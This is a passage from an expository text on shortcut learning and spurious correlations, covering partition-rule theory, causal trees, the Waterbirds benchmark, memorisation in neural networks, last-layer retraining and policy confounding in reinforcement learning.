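The remedies are also opposite. A coarser rule, with fewer cells and more cases in each, usually fixes narrow overfitting. The tag rule needs a finer partition to improve, and it already has only two cells, the fewest a useful rule can have. Merging them would close the shift gap, but only by lowering the learner's accuracy to 50% at both hospitals.

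The argument from a sample of hospitals also assumes that the hospitals differ in the relevant way and that the test hospital resembles some of them. If they all sent their sickest patients to the portable scanner, scans from a hundred hospitals would make the learner rely more on the tag. It therefore seems best to distinguish the two gaps and, if "overfitting" is used for both, to say whether a rule has overfitted to its sample or to its source.

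The second failure is harder to name precisely. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It proposes calling a feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, judged by the model's performance on examples where the two features conflict. Tag and lesion conflict in 100 of the 1,000 training scans, and the tag rule gets all 100 wrong.

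Such a check needs new examples, because the learner that splits by serial code has stored an answer for each of the same 100 training scans and gets them all right. On new scans from the same hospital where the tag and lesion conflict, it is right only 10% of the time.

### What mathematicians have proved about partition rules

Statisticians call a rule that takes a majority vote within each cell a histogram or partitioning rule. Such a rule is *consistent* if its expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the data grow. A 1996 textbook by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi gives two conditions that together guarantee consistency: the cell around a randomly chosen case shrinks towards a point, and the number of training cases in that cell grows without limit.

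Pestov proves a version in which the cells need not shrink geometrically, as long as the average chance of a label within a cell approaches the chance for each individual situation in it. In a sufficient partition these chances are equal, but here they need to be equal only in the limit. The theorem therefore requires the harm from merged situations to disappear while the cells fill up.

These demands compete for the same data. *Global Minima of DNNs* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) uses cubic cells of width s in d dimensions and requires log(n)/(n s^d) to approach zero as the number of cases n grows. Halving the width in ten dimensions makes about a thousand times as many cells, so a learner can do this only rarely.

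One way to limit the number of cells is to split only where the data seem to justify it. *Rule Induction Partitioning Estimator* (Margot, Baudry and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that keeps a rule only if the average outcome among the cases it covers differs enough from the overall average. The algorithm was tested on simulated data with ten features, each divided into five classes. A full grid would have had almost ten million cells for 3,000 training cases. The algorithm selected ten rules, which used only the two features that affected the outcome. In another simulation, where five of 1,000 features mattered, a decision tree and a random forest overfitted, while the algorithm generalised better with 14 rules.

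Both test sets were random parts of the same simulated data, so these results concern the estimation gap. The scanner tag would easily pass the algorithm's check, because 90% of the patients with the portable tag need treatment, compared with 50% of all patients.

Consistency is a similarly limited guarantee. Pestov's theorem assumes that training and new cases come from the same distribution, and it compares the learner's error with that of the best rule using only what the learner can observe. With blurred scans, the tag rule is consistent because its error at the training hospital approaches 10%, the lowest possible there for a learner that can't see lesions. The theorem doesn't cover other hospitals.

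#### Perfect training scores, good and bad

Mücke and Steinwart show that two rules can both have the lowest possible training error and still perform very differently on new cases. They start with an ordinary histogram rule and change its answer in a tiny neighbourhood around each training case, so that the rule fits every case (barring identical cases with different labels). New cases almost never fall into these neighbourhoods, so the error on them depends on the rule's answers everywhere else. One version keeps the histogram's answers there and is consistent, while the other gives the opposite answers and its error approaches the worst possible.

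The scanner example works the same way if the serial codes never recur. A learner could store the right answer for each of the 1,000 training scans and follow the tag for any scan with a new code. It would be right for 100% of the training patients, 90% of new patients at the training hospital and 50% of patients at the test hospital. Another learner could store the same answers but go against the tag for new codes, and it would be right for 100%, 10% and 50% of those groups, respectively.

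The first learner has fitted all the noise in its sample without predicting any worse, so a perfect training score does not prove harmful overfitting either. Mücke and Steinwart prove a similar result for neural networks with two hidden layers. They conclude that, for networks trained in the usual way, only a validation set can distinguish good fits from bad ones. A validation set from the training hospital would distinguish these two learners, but it would not show that the better one is useless at the test hospital.

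#### How error can rise with more data

With a fixed partition, more cases never raise the expected error. But a rule usually has to split its cells at some point to be consistent, and the error can jump when it does. Pestov explains this using the example of a cell in which one label is rare.

Suppose 5% of the patients in a cell have some complication, and the learner predicts by a majority vote of three training patients. The best prediction is "no complication", which is wrong 5% of the time. The vote is wrong 5.7% of the time, because occasionally at least two of the three training patients have the complication. Splitting the cell into equal halves, one in which 10% of patients have the complication and one in which nobody does, raises the expected error to 6.1%, even with three training patients in each half, twice as many in total as before.

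The split concentrates the rare cases in one half, where they are more likely to form a majority by chance. The chance of a wrong majority rises from 0.7% in the original cell to 2.8% in that half. The split has no benefit to offset this, because "no complication" is still the best answer in both halves. The original cell was insufficient because it merged patients with different chances of a complication, and the split followed a real difference between them. The split still did harm, because the difference was too small to change the best answer and there were too few cases to estimate it well.

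Devroye and his co-authors conjectured that every universally consistent rule, one that is consistent for every distribution, must sometimes get worse with more data. Pestov disproved this by constructing a universally consistent rule that never gets worse. It splits a cell only after a separate batch of cases has shown a real mixture of labels, then uses fresh cases to choose the labels for the new cells. It doesn't split cells in which nearly every case has the same label. The proof holds for any distribution, as long as the distribution doesn't change.

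#### Is there a worst number of cells?

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, finds one in a simple model. His learner finds a solution for a cell the first time it encounters that cell, and reuses it afterwards. With K equally likely cells and t trials, the expected error is proportional to

(1/K) (1 − 1/K)^t,

which is largest when K = t + 1. After 1,000 trials, the worst number of cells would be 1,001. With far fewer cells, the learner has already met nearly all of them. With far more, most are new to it, but the model assumes that a mistake in a smaller cell costs less. Novikov compares this peak to double descent, in which the test error of a model peaks when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data, though he notes that the mechanisms differ.

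The model is of limited help with insufficient partitions because its formula counts only errors in cells the learner has not yet encountered. With two cells, the calculated error nearly disappears after a dozen trials, even if each cell merges situations that need opposite answers. The peak also depends on the assumption that mistakes in small cells do little harm. If the learner used a majority vote in each occupied cell and a coin toss in empty ones, its expected accuracy on new patients would keep falling towards 50% as the number of irrelevant splits grew.

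### How small cells inflate the effect of a rule

People often want to know how large an effect is in a particular cell, as well as which answer is best there. Small cells give especially misleading estimates of size if someone searches through them for the largest effect. If the 1,000 coin-flip cases from earlier are split into 100 cells of ten, there is a 66% chance that at least one cell has nine or ten heads. A search for the largest effect will find such a cell, where predicting heads was right at least 90% of the time, but the same prediction will be right half the time on new cases.

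Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, prove that something similar happens to a widely used method. A causal tree repeatedly splits patients into groups by a threshold on one variable, such as age, choosing the split that makes the estimated treatment effects differ most between groups. It can then estimate the effect in each final group by comparing treated and untreated patients. Cattaneo and colleagues study a deliberately easy case, a randomised experiment in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, so every split is irrelevant.

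Even then, the tree tends to split off very small groups. Two thresholds near the middle of the age range divide the patients in almost the same way, so they give similar results. Thresholds near the ends cut off small groups that differ a lot from each other, so a large difference is more likely to arise there by chance.

As a result, the error in the worst-estimated group can fall more slowly than any power of the sample size. With a fixed partition, four times as many patients would roughly halve the error of each estimate. The theorem allows for cases where halving the worst error takes a million times as many patients, with a probability that does not vanish as the sample grows. The average error over all patients can still be small, because few patients belong to the badly estimated groups, so the problem is easy to miss in an overall score. It matters most to someone using the tree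 to make a decision about one patient.

A minimum group size would reduce this noise, but Cattaneo and colleagues point out that larger groups can merge patients whose effects differ, which brings back the error of an insufficient partition.

Another common remedy is "honesty", which uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects. This prevents the luck that made a group look interesting from also inflating its estimated effect. It doesn't make the group larger, though, and Cattaneo and colleagues prove that it improves their bound only by a factor of √(log log n), which is about 1.6 for a million patients. An earlier paper, *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022), found that even a single split has a non-trivial chance of leaving a group with only a few observations, and that more splits make the problem worse.

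*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) concludes that honesty's impact on accuracy depends on the application. When effects vary in complicated ways, deeper trees that use the same data to choose splits and estimate effects can have lower overall error, because they capture more of the real differences.

Budhathoki and colleagues keep all the data together and penalise small groups directly. They take the difference in outcome between the cases that a rule covers and the rest, and subtract

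β/(2√n₁) + β/(2√n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases inside and outside the rule. In their experiments β is 2, which corresponds to a confidence level of about 95%. (With control variables, they do this within each group and average the results.)

Suppose 580 of 1,000 patients recover. One rule covers four patients, all of whom recovered, compared with 58% of the rest. Another covers 400 patients, of whom 70% recovered, compared with 50% of the rest. The differences in recovery rate are 42 and 20 points, so a search using only these differences would rank the four-patient rule higher. The penalty changes the scores to −11 and +11 points, which reverses the order. The researchers also add one to each count in the table of cases, so that a rule that covers nobody in some group still has a score.

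The score was tested on simulated data in which one variable affected the outcome and five did not. Across samples of 100 to 3,000 cases, the rule chosen by the penalised score consistently had a true effect closer to the largest possible one than the rule chosen by the plain difference did. In another test, the penalised score recovered the single correct rule more often than two common alternatives. That comparison is harder to interpret because the alternatives also did not adjust for the confounder.

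On passenger data from the *Titanic*, the highest-scoring rule predicted survival for women in first or second class, with a score of 0.576. The next two rules added a limit on the number of relatives aboard. Each covered slightly fewer passengers and scored slightly lower, at 0.573 and 0.572, so the search ranked them below the simpler rule.

Neither honesty nor the penalty would do much to stop a learner from relying on the scanner tag. A learner that chose the tag using one half of the training scans would find it just as predictive in the other half. Among the 1,000 scans, 90% of patients with the portable tag need treatment, compared with 10% of the rest. With 500 patients in each group, the penalty lowers this difference only from 80 percentage points to 71.

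## Why do neural networks rely on the cue when the better feature is in view?

When the scans were blurred, the scanner tag was the best feature available to the learner. But neural networks often rely on a cue even when the core feature is clearly visible. In those cases the input is sufficient, and the problem is the rule the network learns from it.

Researchers usually study this with Waterbirds, a data set that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. Its makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the sizes of the four training groups:

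| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Their text attaches the numbers to the groups in a different order, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so the largest group has to be landbirds on land.)

A rule that used only the background would be right for 95% of these 4,795 images. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports another 1,199 images for validation and 5,794 for testing. In both sets, each kind of bird appears on each background half the time, so the background carries no information about the bird.

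*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports results from training ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds five times. On average, the network correctly classified 99.6% of landbirds on land and 96.5% of waterbirds on water, but only 86.5% of landbirds on water and 72.9% of waterbirds on land. Weighting these figures by the sizes of the training groups gives an estimated same-source accuracy of 98.1%. Accuracy on the test set was 91.2%, so the shift gap is about 7 points.

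A rule that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land, so the network evidently uses both the background and the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. It misclassifies a bird on an unusual background when the background's score outweighs the bird's.

Unfamiliar backgrounds may also cause some of those errors. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, where it could not have learned any correlation with the background. On ordinary Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of a network trained on the usual data, presumably because its training images had no scenery. A network trained with evenly mixed backgrounds reached 91.9%.

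### Why training picks up the cue first

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. A model with two inputs is enough to show why this favours some cues. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The core input is y itself. The cue input is γa, where γ measures how strongly the background registers compared with the bird. The model computes a score

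f = w₁y + w₂γa

and answers "waterbird" if it is positive. In the training data, a equals y with probability ρ.

Under the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), each example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Both weights start at zero, so p is initially 1/2 for every example, and the average negative gradient is 1/2 for the core weight and γ(2ρ − 1)/2 for the cue weight. The score multiplies the cue weight by γ again, so the cue's contribution to the score initially grows γ²(2ρ − 1) times as fast as the core feature's.

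For ρ = 0.95 and γ = 1, that factor is 0.9, so the core feature is slightly ahead. For γ = 5, it is 22.5, so a prominent cue can get far ahead of a perfectly reliable feature despite being wrong 5% of the time.

Once the model predicts as well as it can from the cue, p is ρ for a typical image and 1 − ρ for an exception. The average push on the core weight is now

ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ),

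or 4ρ(1 − ρ) times what it was at the start. At a correlation of 95% this leaves 19% of the original push, and at 99% about 4%. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the same factor for a network with one hidden layer, assuming that one part of the network has fully learned the cue and the rest has learned almost nothing.

The push on the core weight gets weaker but doesn't disappear. At this point, the typical images' upward push on the cue weight exactly cancels the exceptions' downward push, while both groups push the core weight up. With an endless supply of new examples, the network should eventually rely on the core feature rather than the cue.

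Qiu and colleagues tested this with strings of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten entries and the cue was the product of four others, and the two products agreed 90% of the time. Such a product is called a *parity*. Knowing all but one of its entries reveals nothing about the result, so researchers can control its difficulty by choosing how many entries to include. At the start of training, adding two entries to a parity weakens its gradient signal by a factor of roughly the length of the string, so the four-entry cue starts with a much stronger gradient signal than the ten-entry feature.

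The network had 100 hidden units and was trained on fresh strings throughout. It learned the cue first. Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a cue nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Strengthening the correlation between cue and label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose sharply. Even when cue and label agreed 99% of the time, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly. When the researchers limited the amount of data, slower learning coincided with worse final performance.

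However, networks do not always learn the cue before the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues used *staircase* functions, the network learned both at the same time. In these functions, learning a product of a few entries helps with learning the next, longer product. Qiu and colleagues consider them more like real data.

Learning the core feature also did not erase the cue. Separate groups of hidden units represented the two, and at high correlations the cue's units kept their weights long after the network had fully learned the core feature. At a correlation of around 60% they faded. The cue persists because it still lowers the average loss a little as long as the predictions from the core feature are less than certain. At a correlation of 90%, the cue contribution to the score that minimises the loss is 2.2 before the network has learned anything about the core feature, and it falls towards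 1.1 as the core feature's contribution grows. (Qiu and colleagues say it falls to zero, but minimising their formula for the loss gives half the starting value.) By then the core feature outweighs the cue and the answers are all correct, so the cue affects only the network's confidence.

### Shortcuts as the fastest patterns to learn

Real images have many more than two features, and those features overlap. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse this case in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, using the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns of output across the inputs that training adjusts independently, each at a speed set by its *eigenvalue*. In an extremely wide network trained on squared error, the remaining error along a pattern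 with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time.

In the two-input model, suppose the background registers twice as strongly as the bird (γ = 2) and matches it 95% of the time. The kernel of a linear model is just the inner product of the inputs, and its eigenvalues here are those of the matrix of average products:

| | Bird | Background |
|---|---|---|
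| Bird | 1 | 1.8 |
| Background | 1.8 | 4 |

They are 4.84 and 0.16. The faster pattern is mostly the background with a little of the bird, and training fits it 31 times as fast as the slower one. The slower pattern raises the weight of the bird and lowers that of the background. If training stopped after fitting the fast pattern but before making much progress on the slow one, the output for a typical image would be 0.95 times its label, close to the target. The output for an exception would be −0.59 times its label, which is the wrong answer.

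Lim and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks and clustered data. Directions towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, and if most of the data share a cue, the large clusters are the ones with the cue.

They also consider the weights after training. Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the data, and their centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. The weight of each cluster's direction is then π/(σ² + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If it is 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.98. The large cluster therefore keeps its extra influence only if examples within a cluster differ a good deal from each other, as photographs do.

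The evidence for real networks is less direct. Lim and colleagues broke down a small convolutional network's outputs into such patterns and mapped the pixels that each pattern depended on. On Waterbirds, the patterns with large eigenvalues depended on the background. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender. There, the patterns with large eigenvalues depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair. The theory covers linear networks, and the kernel stays fixed during training only in the limit of infinite width.

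Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the difference in speed in a ResNet-50. While training it on Waterbirds, they recorded its scores for pictures of landbirds on land, for the birds alone, and for the backgrounds alone. The background scores settled much earlier than the bird scores. Their theorem has a condition much like the one above. The strength of the cue times (2α − 1), where α is the share of typical examples, must exceed the strength of the core feature. When this condition holds, the expected loss on every exception early in training is higher than the loss from a coin toss.

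### How spare capacity makes it worse

A fully trained network can still fail because it can memorize the exceptions without learning the core feature. In the parity experiments, new exceptions kept coming until the network had learned that feature. But Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, and a large network can memorize the label for each, much as the learner with serial codes stored an answer for each scan. Once it labels all 56 correctly with near certainty, 1 − p is close to zero for them as well, and hardly any push towards the core feature is left.

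In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found early evidence of this by training models of different sizes. They weighted the examples so that all four groups counted equally, which on Waterbirds makes each waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. They varied the width of a neural network for CelebA, and the number of random features computed from a fixed network's output for Waterbirds.

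| | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell with model size, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. With unweighted training, the worst group did badly at every size. Small models therefore don't avoid the cue without weighting, and the experiment shows that large models lose the benefit of weighting.

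Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to reach zero training error in a way that requires little memorisation. In their simulation of 3,000 examples, the cue matches the label 90% of the time and the core features are much noisier than the cue. A model that follows the cue has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that follows the best rule based on the core features alone would have to memorise about 480, because that rule is wrong about 16% of the time. The largest models had a worst-group error of around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small one. When the researchers removed the cue or made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones.

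As in the biopsy example, the cue in this simulation predicts the training labels better than the core features do. Equal group weights remove that advantage, because the cue then matches the label in exactly half of the weighted data. A small model can't memorise the examples where the cue and label disagree, so it has to use the core features to get them right.

The researchers also tried discarding typical examples until the groups were equal in size, which would shrink Waterbirds from 4,795 images to 224. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the original, did about as well as a small model trained on the full dataset.

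#### A proof, and a training method based on it

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, prove that memorisation can determine whether a model succeeds or fails. Their linear model takes as input a core feature, a cue scaled up by γ, and d random noise values that differ between examples. The cue agrees with the label more than half the time in training and exactly half the time at test.

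Without the noise, training first increases the cue's weight, but the exceptions then shift the model to the core feature. Its accuracy on new examples approaches 100% as the training set grows. With the noise, the model still gets every training example right, but on new examples it follows the cue, which is right half the time. The model can use the noise to identify individual examples. If d is much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples, the noise in any two examples is nearly unrelated, so the model can correct its answer for one exception without affecting the others. The proof also requires γ to be large enough that the model learns the cue first.

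This contrast assumes that the core feature determines the label and that nothing else makes the model favour the cue. In the biopsy case, a learner would rely on the cue without memorising anything.

Bayat and colleagues derive a method from this, memorisation-aware training, which uses a model's predictions on examples it has not seen. They train two networks, each on a random half of the data, in a way that encourages both to use the cue. Each network then predicts the labels in the other's half. They add the logarithms of these predicted probabilities to the final network's scores while training it.

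Suppose the held-out prediction for a waterbird on land is 90% "landbird". The addition puts "landbird" ahead by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and the final network has to overcome this with its own evidence. For a waterbird on water, a 90% prediction of "waterbird" puts the correct label ahead by the same amount, so the network gains less from learning the background. The additions are not used at test time.

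Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% with ordinary training to 88.1% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. It rose from 67.9% to 74.6% on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the cue is negation words. These runs used group labels to select the final model but not to train it. The CelebA and MultiNLI averages were the highest in the comparison, but two other methods reached about 90.5% on Waterbirds, and the lead on MultiNLI is small compared with the variation between runs.

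Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much including each example in the training data raised the network's confidence in that example's label. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, this effect was larger for exceptions than for typical images, as one would expect if the network had memorised the exceptions. After memorisation-aware training, the effect was smaller overall and similarly distributed in the two groups.

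#### Which examples create the reliance?

If some examples teach the cue and others teach the core feature, choosing the training data well and training as usual might be enough, and Fazla and Hashemi try this. Common measures of an example's difficulty depend on the network's loss, which mostly reflects whether the cue fits, so an ordinary duck on grass can count as harder than a strange-looking duck on a lake.

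They therefore measure each example's difficulty twice, once for the cue and once for the core feature. The first network trains with extra weight on the examples it finds easy, which makes it concentrate on the cue. The second trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its scores, so it has to learn what the first one missed. In each network, an example's difficulty is its loss added up over training. They use both difficulty scores to select examples, without group labels. Training an ordinary network on a selected tenth of Waterbirds improved its worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

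Fazla and Hashemi also cite a data-selection study which found that a few examples with a simple cue and a hard core feature can be enough to make a network rely mainly on the cue. If that holds generally, this reliance comes from particular typical examples as well as from the shortage of exceptions. A photo of a waterbird half hidden by reeds on an obvious lake is similar to a blurred scan with a legible tag. The bird is visible, but the network can get the label right more easily from the lake.

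The selection probably has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested deleting the few training examples with a cue after a network had learned the cue. Training the network on the remaining data for 70 more epochs, as many as in the original training, left its reliance on the cue about the same on all three data sets. That fits with the parity experiments, where the cue's units persisted, since data without the cue don't train the network to ignore it.

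### Is the core feature already in the network?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn to recognize birds well and still have high worst-group error. When they removed the backgrounds from the test images, a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary images scored 93.7%. Even a network whose training data contained no exceptions to the link between bird and background went from 38.4% to 94%.

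This led them to *last-layer retraining*. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers. They kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last one with a new layer fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They tried this on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a cue for toxicity.

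| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the network stops using a cue that works for most of that data.

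Before training on these data sets, the networks had already learned from large general collections of images or text, and some of the core features may have come from that earlier training. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top as the cue and a harder image below. When the cue always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and got every mismatched picture in the worst group wrong. Refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy when the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart than 0 and 1. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, refitting worked for all three kinds of image.

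In terms of partitions, the image separates waterbirds from landbirds, and the features that reach the last layer mostly do too. The weighted sum of those features then gives some waterbirds and landbirds the same answer. This evidence suggests that the partition becomes insufficient in the last step, and that the network needs different weights more than new features. Qiu and colleagues found the same in their experiments, where retraining worked by reducing the weights of the units that represented the cue.

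Some researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and mostly explained it away. They found no support for their first hypothesis, that training pulls the features of each class together around the typical examples and that retraining on new data reverses this. They did not see the features pull together, even after three times the usual amount of training.

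They then varied the balance of the groups in both stages, making exceptions anywhere from 5% as common as typical examples to equally common. Retraining generally helped only if the second set was better balanced than the first, and it performed about as well as ordinary training on data with the same balance. The earlier gains came from comparisons with poorly trained baselines, or from held-out sets that were better balanced than the training data. A few combinations of balancing methods still beat ordinary training by more than the variation between runs.

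If the only problem were that the network had memorised its exceptions, retraining the last layer on exceptions it had never seen should help. But the fifth of the Waterbirds training data that Hill and colleagues held out contains only about eleven waterbirds on land. A new last layer may be able to fit those individually too, and even if it can't, they carry little weight against about 700 landbirds on land.

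The features are not always as well separated as they are on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues used the method to make an image network rely more on shape and less on texture. On images where shape and texture conflicted, the share that the network classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on images with altered textures had achieved 81%.

Le and colleagues found a similar limit in photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The researchers report the first change as the improvement in worst-group accuracy, because they define the worst group as the one on which the original network was least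 accurate. The lowest accuracy in any group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%.

The researchers mapped what individual units in the network responded to. Some responded only to the lesion, and others only to the patch or other irrelevant areas. Retraining the last layer kept many of the lesion units and gave the irrelevant ones a weight of zero. But it also kept some units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change how much such a unit counts, but it can't separate the unit's two responses. The researchers show only a few examples and warn that such maps may be inaccurate. If the maps are accurate for these units, part of the problem lies in the earlier layers, which would also need retraining.

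## What happens when an agent's own behaviour creates the correlation?

In *reinforcement learning*, what the learner does affects what it sees next, whereas a network's answers don't change the photographs in Waterbirds. An *agent* acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, the *observation* is the information the agent receives about the state, and the *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward in an episode is the *return*. Because the policy determines which states the agent visits, it also affects which features occur together in the training data. An agent can therefore create a correlation that would not exist if it behaved differently.

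### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward. They mapped which parts of the screen most affected the agents' choices, and the maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

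An agent can use a timer instead of seeing the level because the game is deterministic. If it always presses the same buttons for the first twelve seconds, it always faces the same obstacle at the twelfth second, so it can use the time to decide when to jump as reliably as it could use the sight of the obstacle. On a new level, the time no longer predicts when to jump.

With the scoreboard blacked out during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these modest gains are probably real. Other cues remained, since the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

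New levels of Sonic also have new layouts, so an agent can fail on them for reasons unrelated to the scoreboard. To separate these causes, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the observation changes between levels, while the underlying states, actions and rewards stay the same. An agent in state s observes f(s) and g(s). The function f is the same in every level, while g is redrawn for each. Each contains the whole state, so an agent could learn to act on either.

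In the simplest version, f and g each multiply the state by a matrix, and the action is a weighted sum of the observations. The agent takes a share α of its action from f and 1 − α from g. In a single training level, every value of α produces the same actions and reward. Only α = 1 works in all levels, so training on more levels would reveal the difference, much as scans from more hospitals could reveal the scanner tag. The researchers prove that in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent leaves some weight on g, which guarantees a gap between training and test. In their experiments, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions.

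In several of these tasks, wider or deeper networks had a smaller gap, in contrast to what Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds and CelebA. Song and colleagues also gave networks only g as input, so that they could succeed only by memorising each level. A network's ability to memorise evidently depends on more than its size, since one with about 600,000 parameters memorised 30 levels but not 50, while another with 823,000 parameters and a different structure could not memorise even two.

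### How a habit replaces a memory

Sometimes people introduce the spurious cue into an agent's training data. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull. The trained robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. After the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84%.

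Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe what they call *policy confounding*, a correlation that arises without any such help. Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal indicating which goal to reach. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. After the first step the agent sees only its location, but it can remember earlier observations.

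At first the agent has to remember the signal all the way to the goal. Once it has settled on a route, it always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. From then on, being on the upper path means the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal and choose the goal by its location.

The strength of this correlation depends on the policy. If the two signals are equally common and the agent picks its path at random, its location carries no information about the signal. If it takes the usual path 90% of the time, its location carries 0.53 bits, as much as the scanner tag carried about the patient. If it always takes the usual path, its location carries one bit, enough to identify the signal. As the agent gets better at the task, it strengthens the correlation and removes the exceptions from which it could have learned to remember the signal.

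#### Representations that suffice only under one policy

Suau and colleagues define a *state representation* as a subset of the available variables, which partitions the states into cells that share the same values of those variables. It is *Markov* if, for every action, any two states in the same cell give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cell. It is *π-Markov* if this holds for the states that the policy π visits and the actions it takes there. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the location. Under the settled policy, the location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

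The difference appears when something other than the policy puts the agent in a location. Let R stand for the reward:

R(location = green goal) = +1, but R(do(location = green goal)) = +1 or −1.

The first expression applies to an agent that arrived by following its usual policy, so the signal must have been green. The "do" in the second means that the location is set by intervention, much as "man" did for images, so the agent could have seen any signal. The researchers prove that if a policy lets an agent drop a variable that a minimal Markov representation needs, the policy has confounded the representation. The reduced representation may also contain variables that the full task never needed, such as a timer.

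To test this, they trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from episodes collected with its current policy. They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which moved agents from the upper path to the lower one and vice versa. These routes were also possible in the original maze, but the trained agents could no longer choose the right goal. For an agent that relies only on location, the ice reverses the correlation, because the agent now arrives on the lower path after a green signal.

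During training, the agent's return in the icy maze at first rose along with its return in the ordinary maze, then fell as the agent committed to its routes. The decline is a growing shift gap with little or no estimation gap, even though a test score that rises and then falls is the classic sign of overfitting. PPO was collecting fresh episodes throughout, and the agent would have done just as well on more episodes from the ordinary maze.

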